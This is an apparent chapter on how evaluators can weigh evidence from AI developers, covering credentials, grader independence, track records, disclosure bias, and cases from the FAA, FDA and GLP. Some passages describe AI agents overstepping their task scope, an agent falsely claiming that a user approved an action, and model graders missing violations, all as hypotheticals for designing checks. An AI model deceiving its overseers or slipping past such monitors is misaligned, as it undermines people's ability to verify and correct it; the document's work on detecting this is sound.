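An outside expert who has read only the developer's report is repeating the developer's opinion, so their appraisal is not independent evidence. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has, because predictions that only an expert could make often become easy to check later. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, a company's claims about an earlier agent may become checkable once customers have used it.

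Agreement and interests are the easiest of the five sources of evidence for an evaluator of the scope test to use. The evaluator can check agreement by commissioning a separate set of labels, and Goldman considers interests among the easier facts for an outsider to discover. Arguments help to the extent that the developer's staff will answer questions, and credentials help least in this field.

### Credentials in a young field

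A credential is informative if the people who award it agree on what a competent practitioner must be able to do. Established branches of engineering have had decades to reach that agreement. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a much less settled situation in AI assurance, the business of checking and vouching for AI systems. The sector already employs an estimated 12,500 people in Britain, but technical standards are still developing and it is unclear which combination of skills the work requires. Some certificates of competence exist, but their quality is hard to establish, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one.

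The British government wants to create a profession, but judged that a regulated industry body with its own professional standard might be premature. It planned a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and later work towards certification or registration, perhaps starting with auditors. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the code and the framework among the consortium's tasks. techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Its June 2026 announcement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, reports that the sector still has no agreed competency framework or professional body to uphold standards, and that practitioners are "largely piecing it together themselves".

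The most specific rules are for auditors of AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for developing or using AI. An organisation can seek certification under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that award these certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that this new certification market needs its own competence criteria.

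NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation board uses to assess certification bodies, reproduces the requirements. An auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one of them related to AI systems;
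- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor.

This list requires only one year of work related to AI, and it doesn't require the auditor to have tested a model. A team leader should have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits are enough. This exception is understandable, since few people can have audited against a new standard three times, but it allows someone to lead an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without having taken part in one before.

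Other parts of the scheme give more weight to demonstrated competence. The general rules for certification bodies, which the form also reproduces, require a competent observer to watch a new auditor at work before the body relies on that auditor's skills. Together, the members of the audit team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

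In 2025, UKAS was accrediting certification bodies for this work, and 12 more organisations were applying in a second tranche. It will be easy to read too much into their certificates. NABCB's form requires a certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. If the developer in the running example has a certificate, auditors have examined how it manages AI, but they may not have looked at any transcripts from the scope test.

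### Independence

A highly competent team can still report to the manager who promised the launch date. Two of its graders may label every transcript separately, which satisfies the first railway question, while that manager decides their pay and can send back results. The second question, about who the team reports to, therefore matters as much as the first. The evaluator should also find out who can edit or delay the report, and whether the graders can take a disagreement to someone outside the launch team.

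Nair and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical weights of 0.6 for competence and 0.4 for independence within the personnel factor. An evaluator who combines the two into one rating may let excellent skills make up for a complete lack of independence. Recording them separately is safer because weaknesses in each distort evidence differently. In the model of an unreliable source, poor skills lower r, the probability that the source is reliable. Pressure from a launch manager can also push a, the probability that an unreliable source reports "safe", towards 1. Skill may even make this worse, since a capable team knows better how to design a test that the agent will pass.

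Money can have a similar effect on people outside the company. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. He offers this as evidence of how experts perform under a conflict of interest. But companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, which could explain part of the gap. A reader who knows only the sponsor can't separate the two explanations, but should expect few unfavourable reports from company-funded work either way.

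The rules that NABCB reproduces set a stricter standard of independence. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Someone who has worked for a client as a consultant should normally wait two years before auditing it. Certification bodies must also check ownership, shared resources, contracts and sales commissions for threats to their independence. Even so, the company under audit remains the auditor's client. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories was also a separate company from its customers, yet the largest of them got a conclusion changed.

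Reviewers need relevant experience to judge evidence independently. An outside reviewer who has never worked with agents may have no stake in the launch, but will probably accept the developer's explanation of every doubtful transcript.

### When the grader is a model

Suppose a developer publishes an index of the share of its AI research that its own models lead, and the figure rises steeply over six months. The developer discloses that it used the same models to make the ratings, so the models were rating their own role in the research.

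The disclosure helps a reader decide how much weight to give the figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong or in which direction it is likely to err. A company might like a high number as a sign of progress or a low one as a sign of control. If the rating models tend to give a model too much credit for joint work, more ratings from the same models won't correct that. An evaluator would want a sample that people had rated without knowing the models' ratings. An evaluator would also want to know whether the same model version, with the same instructions, made the first and last ratings, because a change of grader could account for part of the rise.

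Clark leaves open how trust in a research team should account for AI systems that contribute to its work. The factors used to judge people apply only partly to these systems. A high score on a general benchmark, like a degree, shows ability at something other than the task at hand. The nearest thing to a qualification for a grading model is a measured error rate on the kind of transcript it will grade, reported with the conditions under which that rate holds.

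Overall agreement with human graders is a poor measure of how well a model grader catches violations. If ten of 1,000 transcripts contain violations, a model that passes every transcript will agree with a perfect human grader 99% of the time. Relabelling a small random sample doesn't help much either. At that rate, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of fifty contains no violations, in which case evaluators learn nothing about what the model misses.

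The evaluator therefore needs transcripts with known violations, and may have to plant them. If the grading model catches only half of these and raises no false alarms, a report of four violations suggests that there were about eight. A model that catches all of 60 planted violations could still be missing up to about 5% of violations of that kind, at the 95% confidence level. The evaluator, or someone else outside the developer, should write the planted cases and include difficult ones. Some might spread a violation over many harmless-looking commands. In others, the agent might falsely write that the user had approved an action, which tests whether the grading model still flags the action.

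Evaluators also need to measure how independent the models are of each other. Two copies of one model are not two graders in Goldman's sense, and models from different companies may share blind spots if they learned from similar data. In the earlier example, a second, separate grader raised the odds ratio from 4.75 to 22.6. If the second grader is instead a similar model that passes 80% of the violations the first one missed and 98% of the clean transcripts the first one passed, the ratio rises only to about 5.8. An evaluator can check for shared blind spots by giving both models the same planted violations. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, both should miss the same violation about 1% of the time. A joint miss rate of 7% would mean that the second model adds little.

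A person still chooses each grading model, writes its instructions and decides which of its labels people will check. The railway questions, including the one about the manager, apply to that person. The measured error rate holds only for a particular version of the model with particular instructions, so if the developer changes either, the evaluator has to run the planted cases again.

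## What an organisation's track record shows

An organisation's track record is how its earlier claims, commitments and disclosures turned out when somebody could check them. Goldman's reasons for judging experts by their track records apply to companies too. A company's record also reflects the work of people the evaluator will never meet, such as the manager who decides whether a bad result reaches the regulator. But a record contains only what somebody happened to check, and a company has a good deal of control over what gets checked.

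### Claims, commitments, incidents and corrections

The most useful entries in a track record are earlier safety claims that somebody later checked. Suppose the developer of the scope test said last year that its previous agent never deleted files outside its working folder. Once customers have used that agent for six months, the evaluator can look for complaints about missing files. If there are none, and customers would have noticed such a loss, the claim held up. If nobody would have noticed, the evaluator should leave the claim out of the record.

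A commitment can be kept, broken, changed or untested. If a company promises to halt a launch after a bad test result and then launches five products after five clean tests, the promise is still untested, and the company has not yet shown that it would keep it.

For incidents, the evaluator needs to know when the event happened, when the company learned of it and when the company told those affected. OpenAI's handling of access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why these dates matter. The access took place in June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. The gap of at least a month before OpenAI knew raises questions about its monitoring. OpenAI then took between ten days and six weeks to tell the government, a delay it controlled. It may have had good reasons to wait, such as finding out what had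 happened, so an evaluator should ask what it did in that time.

Voluntary corrections are also informative. A developer that finds an error in its published violation rate and raises the figure has shown that it rechecks its work and will publish bad news. Corrections that always improve the developer's figures are much less reassuring, because staff may be looking for mistakes only in results they dislike.

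### Which past claims resemble the new one

To estimate whether a new claim will hold up, an evaluator has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to count. Suppose outsiders have checked ten of a developer's claims. All eight claims about filters that block harmful text held up, but one of the two claims about agents failed. The developer can truthfully say that 90% of its checked claims held up, but the figure for claims about agents is 50%, from only two cases.

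A broader class of past claims gives the evaluator more cases, but they tend to be less relevant. No formula determines how broad the class should be, but the evaluator can ask what could make the new claim false and look for past claims that could have failed in the same way. For example, a claim about the scope test could be false because the grading model missed violations, so earlier claims that relied on a grading model belong in the class even if they concerned a different product. It is best to choose the class before looking at the outcomes, because an evaluator who already knows them can pick a class that supports their existing opinion of the company.

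Companies influence this choice by how they describe a product. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reports that Boeing presented new flight-control software for its 737 MAX airliner as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system. That description could lead a regulator to treat the old system's years of service as evidence about the new software, which later contributed to two fatal crashes.

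A track record can also become out of date. The engineers who used to catch a company's mistakes may leave. A developer with a good record on chatbots may have little experience of agents, which can do harm through a long series of commands. Incentives also change, for example when a competitor is about to launch a similar product or a large customer is waiting. The evaluator should ask which of these have changed since the company earned its record. Bad records can become out of date for the same reasons, but somebody still has to check a company's claim that it has reformed.

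### How much a short record can prove

Let θ be the probability that the developer's next claim of the relevant kind will hold up. An evaluator who knows nothing about the developer might treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *s* of *n* checked claims then hold up, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of each value of θ proportional to

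θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s)

This is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. Its mean, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is the probability that the next claim will hold up. Its 5th percentile is a cautious lower estimate, since the evaluator sees only a 5% chance that θ is below it.

| Claims upheld | Mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None checked | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
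| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 30 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

A record of three claims with no failures is weaker than a record of ten with one failure. The means are close, but after three successes the evaluator can't rule out that about half of the developer's claims are false. For the developer with two checked claims about agents, one of which failed, the mean is 0.50 and the 5th percentile is about 0.14.

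The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which matters a lot when the real record is short. If about eight in ten such claims from other developers had held up, an evaluator might instead start with eight imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. A developer whose record was three successes out of three would then have a mean of 0.85.

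The calculation assumes that past and future claims all have the same probability of holding up and that, once θ is known, one claim's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Ten claims that all rely on the same faulty grading model provide closer to one claim's worth of evidence than ten. If the developer has changed since it made the old claims, the evaluator can give them less weight, though how much less is a matter of judgement. For example, counting each of the ten claims at half its value lowers the mean for nine of ten from 0.83 to 0.79 and the 5th percentile from 0.64 to about 0.5.

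θ is also different from r, the probability in the earlier model that a source is reliable. A company that calls every product safe will usually be right if most products are safe. Suppose an unreliable source always reports "safe", and 83% of a developer's "safe" reports turn out to be true. If half of its products are safe, that rate implies that r is 0.8. If 80% of its products are safe, r is only 0.2, because most of the reports would have been true even if nobody had run a test. The most informative entries in a record are therefore claims that could easily have turned out false.

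### Why a candid company can look worse

A candid organisation has more failures on record than one that discloses little. Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year and discloses 16 of them, while developer B has 40 and discloses 4. Someone who counts disclosed incidents will conclude that A is four times as dangerous, although B had twice as many incidents. If regulators or customers act on that count, they punish A for its honesty and give both companies a reason to disclose less.

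The number of disclosed incidents depends on how many happened, what share the company noticed and what share of those it disclosed. A company that improves its monitoring will therefore appear to get worse. A company with more customers will also have more incidents to disclose, so the evaluator should at least compare rates.

The evaluator can correct for some of this by asking how each failure came to light. An incident that a company reported before anyone else knew of it counts against the product but in favour of the company's candour. If the company already knew of the incident but a journalist, a victim or a regulator exposed it, it counts against both. DeFazio and Larsen, two Democratic members of Congress who had led an investigation of the 737 MAX, described such a case in a letter to the US transportation department's inspector general. They wrote that Boeing discovered that a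 warning about disagreement between two sensors did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, yet kept building aircraft with the fault and concealed it from regulators, airlines and pilots for more than a year. If that account is right, the concealment is a stronger reason to doubt Boeing's other safety reports than the faulty warning is.

Evaluators can also use outside discoveries to estimate how much a company leaves out. Suppose developer A has disclosed 16 incidents and developer B has disclosed 4. An independent researcher then finds ten incidents at each, of which A had already disclosed eight and B only one. This suggests that A discloses about 80% of its incidents and B about 10%, which gives estimated totals of 16/0.8 = 20 incidents for A and 4/0.1 = 40 for B. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in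 a second catch. The method assumes that the researcher is no more likely to find disclosed incidents than hidden ones. In practice, conspicuous incidents are easier to find and harder to conceal, so the estimated totals are probably too low.

Auditing a random sample of past claims against the underlying records is more reliable, if the evaluator has the access to do it. If 30 claims all hold up, the 5th percentile of 0.91 in the table applies only if they were chosen at random, because 30 claims chosen by the developer may be the best of 300. A small random sample can easily miss rare failures, so an evaluator worried about them also needs a targeted search or an independent investigation after an incident.

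### What AI companies did about their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reporting. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

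In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the title's question from the companies' own publications. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They then searched for documents that each company had released by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise.

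Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because the final scores contain roughly as many ones as zeros. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. It's hard to say what would count as having "protected children", for example.

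The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

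These percentages are not reliable track records. OpenAI satisfied 25 of 30 indicators, which the beta calculation would turn into a mean of 0.81, but a zero may mean only that the company published nothing on the subject. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. The indicators are also too different to share one θ, since a company's support for education is weak evidence of whether it will report a failed safety test.

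Some of the points are too generous. The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, but many companies received these points because they made no models that generate audio or images. The researchers also gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

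Because the study uses company sources, its bias differs from that of a count of incidents. Companies gain points for publicising their good work but lose none for failures that only outsiders report. Wang and colleagues checked a few of the companies' claims to have met their commitments, which comes closer to examining a real track record. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

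An evaluator who uses such a study should check the individual scores as well as the averages. The average for model-weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero on this commitment but has 100% in the table of scores. Wang and colleagues published their reasons and sources for every score, so a reader can trace such discrepancies.

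They recommend that future commitments define what would count as sufficient evidence of completion, and that companies report publicly on what they did. They give Anthropic's web page, which lists the actions the company has taken on each of its commitments, as their example of good practice, though they note that the page doesn't prove those actions were enough.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

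A score based on documents from 2024 can't reflect what a company did later. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes competition the reason for the change.

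The pledge was not one of the White House commitments, so the change would not have altered Anthropic's score. An evaluator shouldn't record the change as a broken promise either, unless the pledge had already required the company to pause and it had carried on. But the change is evidence about how long Anthropic's promises last when competition makes them harder to keep. The evaluator should now give less weight to any part of a safety argument that relies on what the company says it will do later, such as withdrawing an agent if customers report violations. The change matters much less for a test result that Anthropic has already produced and others can check.

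### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies in advance

In July 2017, FDA began a pilot programme for software that counts as a medical device. The aim was to find out whether FDA could replace some of its checks on products with judgements about the companies that made them. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer. FDA would appraise a company's culture and working methods, shorten its review of each product and monitor how the products performed in use.

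According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the pilot had nine participants. A US paperwork law requires an agency to get approval before it collects the same information from ten or more people or organisations. FDA also restricted the pilot to one legal route to the market, so few products were eligible. Staff applied the new method to past applications and compared it with the normal review for new ones. FDA still used the normal review to decide whether a product could go on sale.

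In the pilot, FDA found that measurements of how well a company's processes worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone. It collected 250 such measures and grouped them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and returns to the previous version. Some companies could show that staff followed the procedures, while more mature ones could point to occasions when a measurement had led them to improve a product.

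Short summaries of an appraisal worked badly because they raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers who had not taken part in the appraisal needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. Early appraisals were also too vague to support regulatory decisions, because FDA set no criteria in advance to avoid constraining their design too soon.

The FDA concluded that an appraisal of the organisation could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk devices. Even among low-risk devices, the agency said it needed to do more work to identify any for which the appraisal alone would be enough. This makes sense, because a company with excellent engineers and careful records may still have tested its software on the wrong patients. Similarly,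 a developer may run every scope test honestly but write tasks that give its agent no reason to overstep.

After the pilot, FDA still thought that appraising organisations could shorten product reviews, since many development practices are the same across a company's devices. But it abandoned the scheme as impractical under existing law. It could not require participants to provide extra information, and any special rules it made for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies that nobody had appraised. The appraisals rested on the premise that consistent, rigorous processes produce safe software, but the pilot included too few devices to show how well a good appraisal predicts a safe product.

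### The FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has relied far more on the organisations it regulates. Its delegation programme lets a company do certification work on the agency's behalf. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. A unit inside the company represents the FAA and checks Boeing's work, and Boeing pays its members' salaries.

Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. This work included the plans covering MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing had presented as a modification of an older system. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, using data from a single sensor that measured the wings' angle to the oncoming air. AIN attributes this design to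 Boeing's own safety analysis, which had not rated the system-level risks as catastrophic.

A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two crashes that killed 346 people. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The report attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

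The FAA had little chance to discover the problem from what it received. According to AIN, Boeing sent its formal risk assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year certification. FAA managers told investigators that it wasn't unusual for manufacturers to send them so late. In a later audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent.

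Delegation makes it harder to keep a track record up to date. A regulator that trusts a company checks fewer of its claims, so it has less recent evidence about whether the company still deserves that trust. The FAA could have kept checking a random sample of the work it had delegated, including some of the safety assessments, to find out whether Boeing still deserved its trust.

The FAA took back one part of Boeing's authority in stages. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. Congress had ordered a review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes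 Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to protect members from interference, which the panel considered an improvement, but managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine who loses work first. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

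Boeing regained its authority to issue airworthiness certificates after a trial period. FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and the agency would issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025. In July 2026, FAA (2026) said that findings about production quality over the previous eight months had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. It returned the authority for all aircraft of both types from 20 July and said it would continue its inspections and audits.

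This trial was a much better test than a general appraisal of the company. It compared Boeing with the FAA on the same task, at the same time and on the same types of aircraft, so the reference class was clear. An improvement in the factories would have affected both sets of weeks. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, so its staff may have taken more care than they would in an ordinary year. The FAA also announced the result without any figures, so outsiders can't judge how large a difference the trial could have missed.

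The trial covered only the final check on each newly built aircraft. Airways points out that the returned authority does not mean Boeing is certifying the design of the 737 MAX or the 787 again. MCAS was a fault in the design, and every aircraft built exactly to that design had it. Eight months of sound production certificates are therefore good evidence about Boeing's next production certificate but weak evidence about its next safety assessment of new flight-control software.

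## What the development process says about the evidence

A developer may have no track record on claims like the one it is making now. The evaluator can still ask how the company is doing the new work, for example whether staff followed a defined method, whether colleagues reviewed the results, and whether someone recorded which version of the system they tested. These practices support the evidence only if they make errors less likely, and it is surprisingly hard to find out how much less likely.

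### From process to product

Each part of a process guards against particular errors. In the scope test, a written labelling rule makes it harder for graders to settle doubtful cases in their employer's favour. Version control, which records every change to a file, can show which version of the agent the staff tested. A qualified tool is one that someone has checked for the job, such as a grading model with a measured error rate. Internal challenge, in which colleagues are supposed to attack the result, may expose tasks that give the agent no reason to overstep.

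Let e be the probability that an analysis contains a serious error, and d the probability that a review would catch it. If the reviewer finds nothing, the probability that the analysis still contains an error is

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)]

With e = 0.2 and d = 0.7, a clean review lowers the probability of an error from 20% to 7%. If the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that the reviewer signed the form without reading the analysis, the probability falls only to 13%. If the reviewer looked only at the analysis, d is zero for badly chosen tasks, so the review should not reduce the evaluator's doubts about the tasks. The evaluator therefore needs to know which errors the process could have caught, as well as whether staff followed it.

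### Integrity levels

Safety standards turn this inference into rules. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 means it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 times it is needed, and level 4 means between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Engineers choose the level according to how much risk the system has to remove. For software, the standard recommends development and testing techniques that become more demanding at higher levels.

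DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. Standish's thesis *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, sponsored by Dstl, describes the usual reasoning. The developer follows a process covering the software's whole life cycle, an assessor judges how well the developer met the objectives, and this degree of compliance is supposed to justify a degree of confidence in the software.

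Critics of integrity levels object that too few data exist to link the recommended techniques to the failure rates. DO-178C avoids part of this problem because it attaches no failure rate to its levels, but an evaluator then can't tell from compliance how often the software will fail.

The missing data are hard to collect because they require so many tests. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, a system must pass about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. A system that failed exactly that often would pass them all only about 1% of the time, since 0.9999^46,000 is roughly 0.01. To find out whether the techniques for level 4 produce level 4 software, researchers would have to run at least this many realistic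 tests on each of many products.

ONR doesn't let compliance make up for the missing tests. It considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best figure that anyone can justify with current techniques for a single computer-based safety system. Level 4 begins at that figure, so in practice ONR won't accept a level 4 claim for such a system, however carefully its developers worked.

Process maturity is a broader measure of how consistently a company defines, measures and improves its methods. Researchers can compare maturity ratings with defect counts, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a mature company may find more defects by looking harder, and may also have better engineers or easier projects. Defects that users find after release are a fairer measure, if researchers allow for the product's size and how heavily people use it. Even then, a low rate of ordinary defects wouldn't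 rule out a design mistake like the one Boeing and the FAA missed in the 737 MAX while following the established process.

### Writing process evidence into the case

In *Representing Process Characteristics to Increase Confidence in Assurance Case Arguments*, Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz (2019) worked out what an assurance case should record about process. An assurance case is like a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security. They combined three earlier lists, including the one by Nair and colleagues, with a review of published cases for a medical pump, Baltic airspace and the London Underground.

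Their scheme covers the artefact, which is the document or result that serves as evidence, and its author, process, tools, contents, language, associated artefacts and reviews. The entry for associated artefacts reveals hidden dependencies. In the scope test, it would list the study that measured the grading model's error rate, showing readers that the violation count depends on that study. The entry for reviews covers both that a review took place and what the author did about the reviewers' remarks.

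Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz want each piece of process evidence to address a particular doubt. If the doubt is whether a team found all the hazards, the team leader's experience of hazard analysis belongs in the confidence argument, but a certificate in project management does not. General details, such as the author's name and the document's version, stay with the artefact. This should keep confidence arguments from listing every good practice the company can think of, which is a common fault.

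To test the scheme, they rewrote one existing assurance case and found the approach usable. They acknowledge that it needs sounder validation, and they did not test whether readers of the new version judged the evidence better.

They also treat published standards as trustworthy and don't expect the writer of a case to look for weaknesses in them. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, instead advises developers to judge every component and tool on merits they can verify, whatever standards it is said to meet. Its checklists cover whether the test environment is reproducible and whether anyone has an incentive to manipulate the list of known faults. The foundation's approach is safer for frontier AI, where standards are new and nobody knows how well they work.

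### The dispute over Good Laboratory Practice

American regulators introduced Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) after the fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. Thirty years later, scientists were arguing about whether GLP compliance should count as a sign of a study's quality. The argument was about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and can linings that can act like the hormone oestrogen.

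Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, complained that American and European regulators had judged BPA safe mainly because of two industry-funded GLP studies. The regulators had given much less weight to hundreds of studies by academic and government scientists, many of which reported harm at low doses. Myers and colleagues argued that GLP governs record-keeping, not the quality of a study's design or the sensitivity of its tests.

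Myers and colleagues gave examples of GLP studies that might have missed a real effect. In two of them, the researchers gave some animals an oestrogenic drug as a positive control, to check that the experiment could detect the kind of effect they were looking for. The drug had no effect, and a US expert panel rejected both studies as unusable. Another study used a strain of rat that, according to Myers and colleagues, responded to oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill.

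Rochelle Tyl had led the rat study and a later mouse study that they also criticised. She replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009) that exploratory research often uses few animals, unvalidated measurements, and doses or routes of exposure that aren't relevant to humans. One report of enlarged prostates at low doses came from groups of six or seven mice, and larger studies could not reproduce it. Her mouse study had 28 animals of each sex per group in each generation, and its positive control did produce an effect. She explained that the dose had to be high because the animals received it in their food, which is also how people take in most of their BPA.

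In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009), Becker, Janus and colleagues defended GLP on behalf of chemical industry and other trade associations. They agreed that it should not be the sole criterion, but thought that GLP studies deserve greater weight because regulators can audit the raw data, whereas journal reviewers usually see only a summary.

The mouse study also had an error that good records should prevent. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, pointed out that the published paper gave the animals' age as about 14 weeks. Tyl had since told one hearing that they were six months old and another that they were five months old. The age matters because prostates grow as mice mature, and Myers and colleagues thought the prostates in this study were suspiciously large. They also mentioned a fire that had released BPA into the laboratory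 about three years before the experiments. Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, answered that her earlier reply had dealt with the ages and weights, and that the study had gone through formal quality assurance.

Industry had paid for Tyl's studies and vom Saal's own laboratory had reported the enlarged prostates, so both sides had a stake in the outcome. Each also had a valid point. An inspector could use GLP records to establish how old the mice were, which would be much harder with an ordinary journal article, but those records couldn't show whether a strain of rat was sensitive enough to reveal low-dose effects. If Myers and colleagues described the regulators' reasoning correctly, the regulators used GLP compliance, which is a sign that evidence is trustworthy, to decide whether the evidence was appropriate.

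### Production excellence and independent checks

ONR asks for two kinds of evidence about a computer-based safety system. The first, production excellence, means the developer followed accepted design standards, had a modern quality-management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must validate it. The second, independent confidence-building, comes from a team with no ties to the suppliers. This team examines the finished system, checks how the suppliers designed and built it, and assesses their tests.

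The independent team should use different methods from the supplier's where practical. As with two graders, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. In the earlier example, a second review that also catches 70% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated to the first review's, lowers the probability of a serious error from 7% to about 2%.

Strong evidence from either the production process or the independent check may reduce what the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects of the other, but both must be sound. If the production process has a weakness, the nuclear site's operator must compensate with work that addresses it. That work doesn't also count as the independent check, which has to be suitably different.

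When the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR treats them as evidence against the process that let them through. As well as correcting the faults, the operator must examine the process again for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is adequate. The faults suggest that d in the formula was lower than everyone had assumed.

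Standish argues in his thesis for giving process evidence a smaller role. He warns that an assessor who accepts only process evidence may exclude good technical solutions, and he developed a method for combining varied, independent evidence. He concludes from defence case studies that this method can achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. But equivalent compliance doesn't prove equivalent safety, for the same reason that an integrity level isn't a measured failure rate.

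### Examining safety culture

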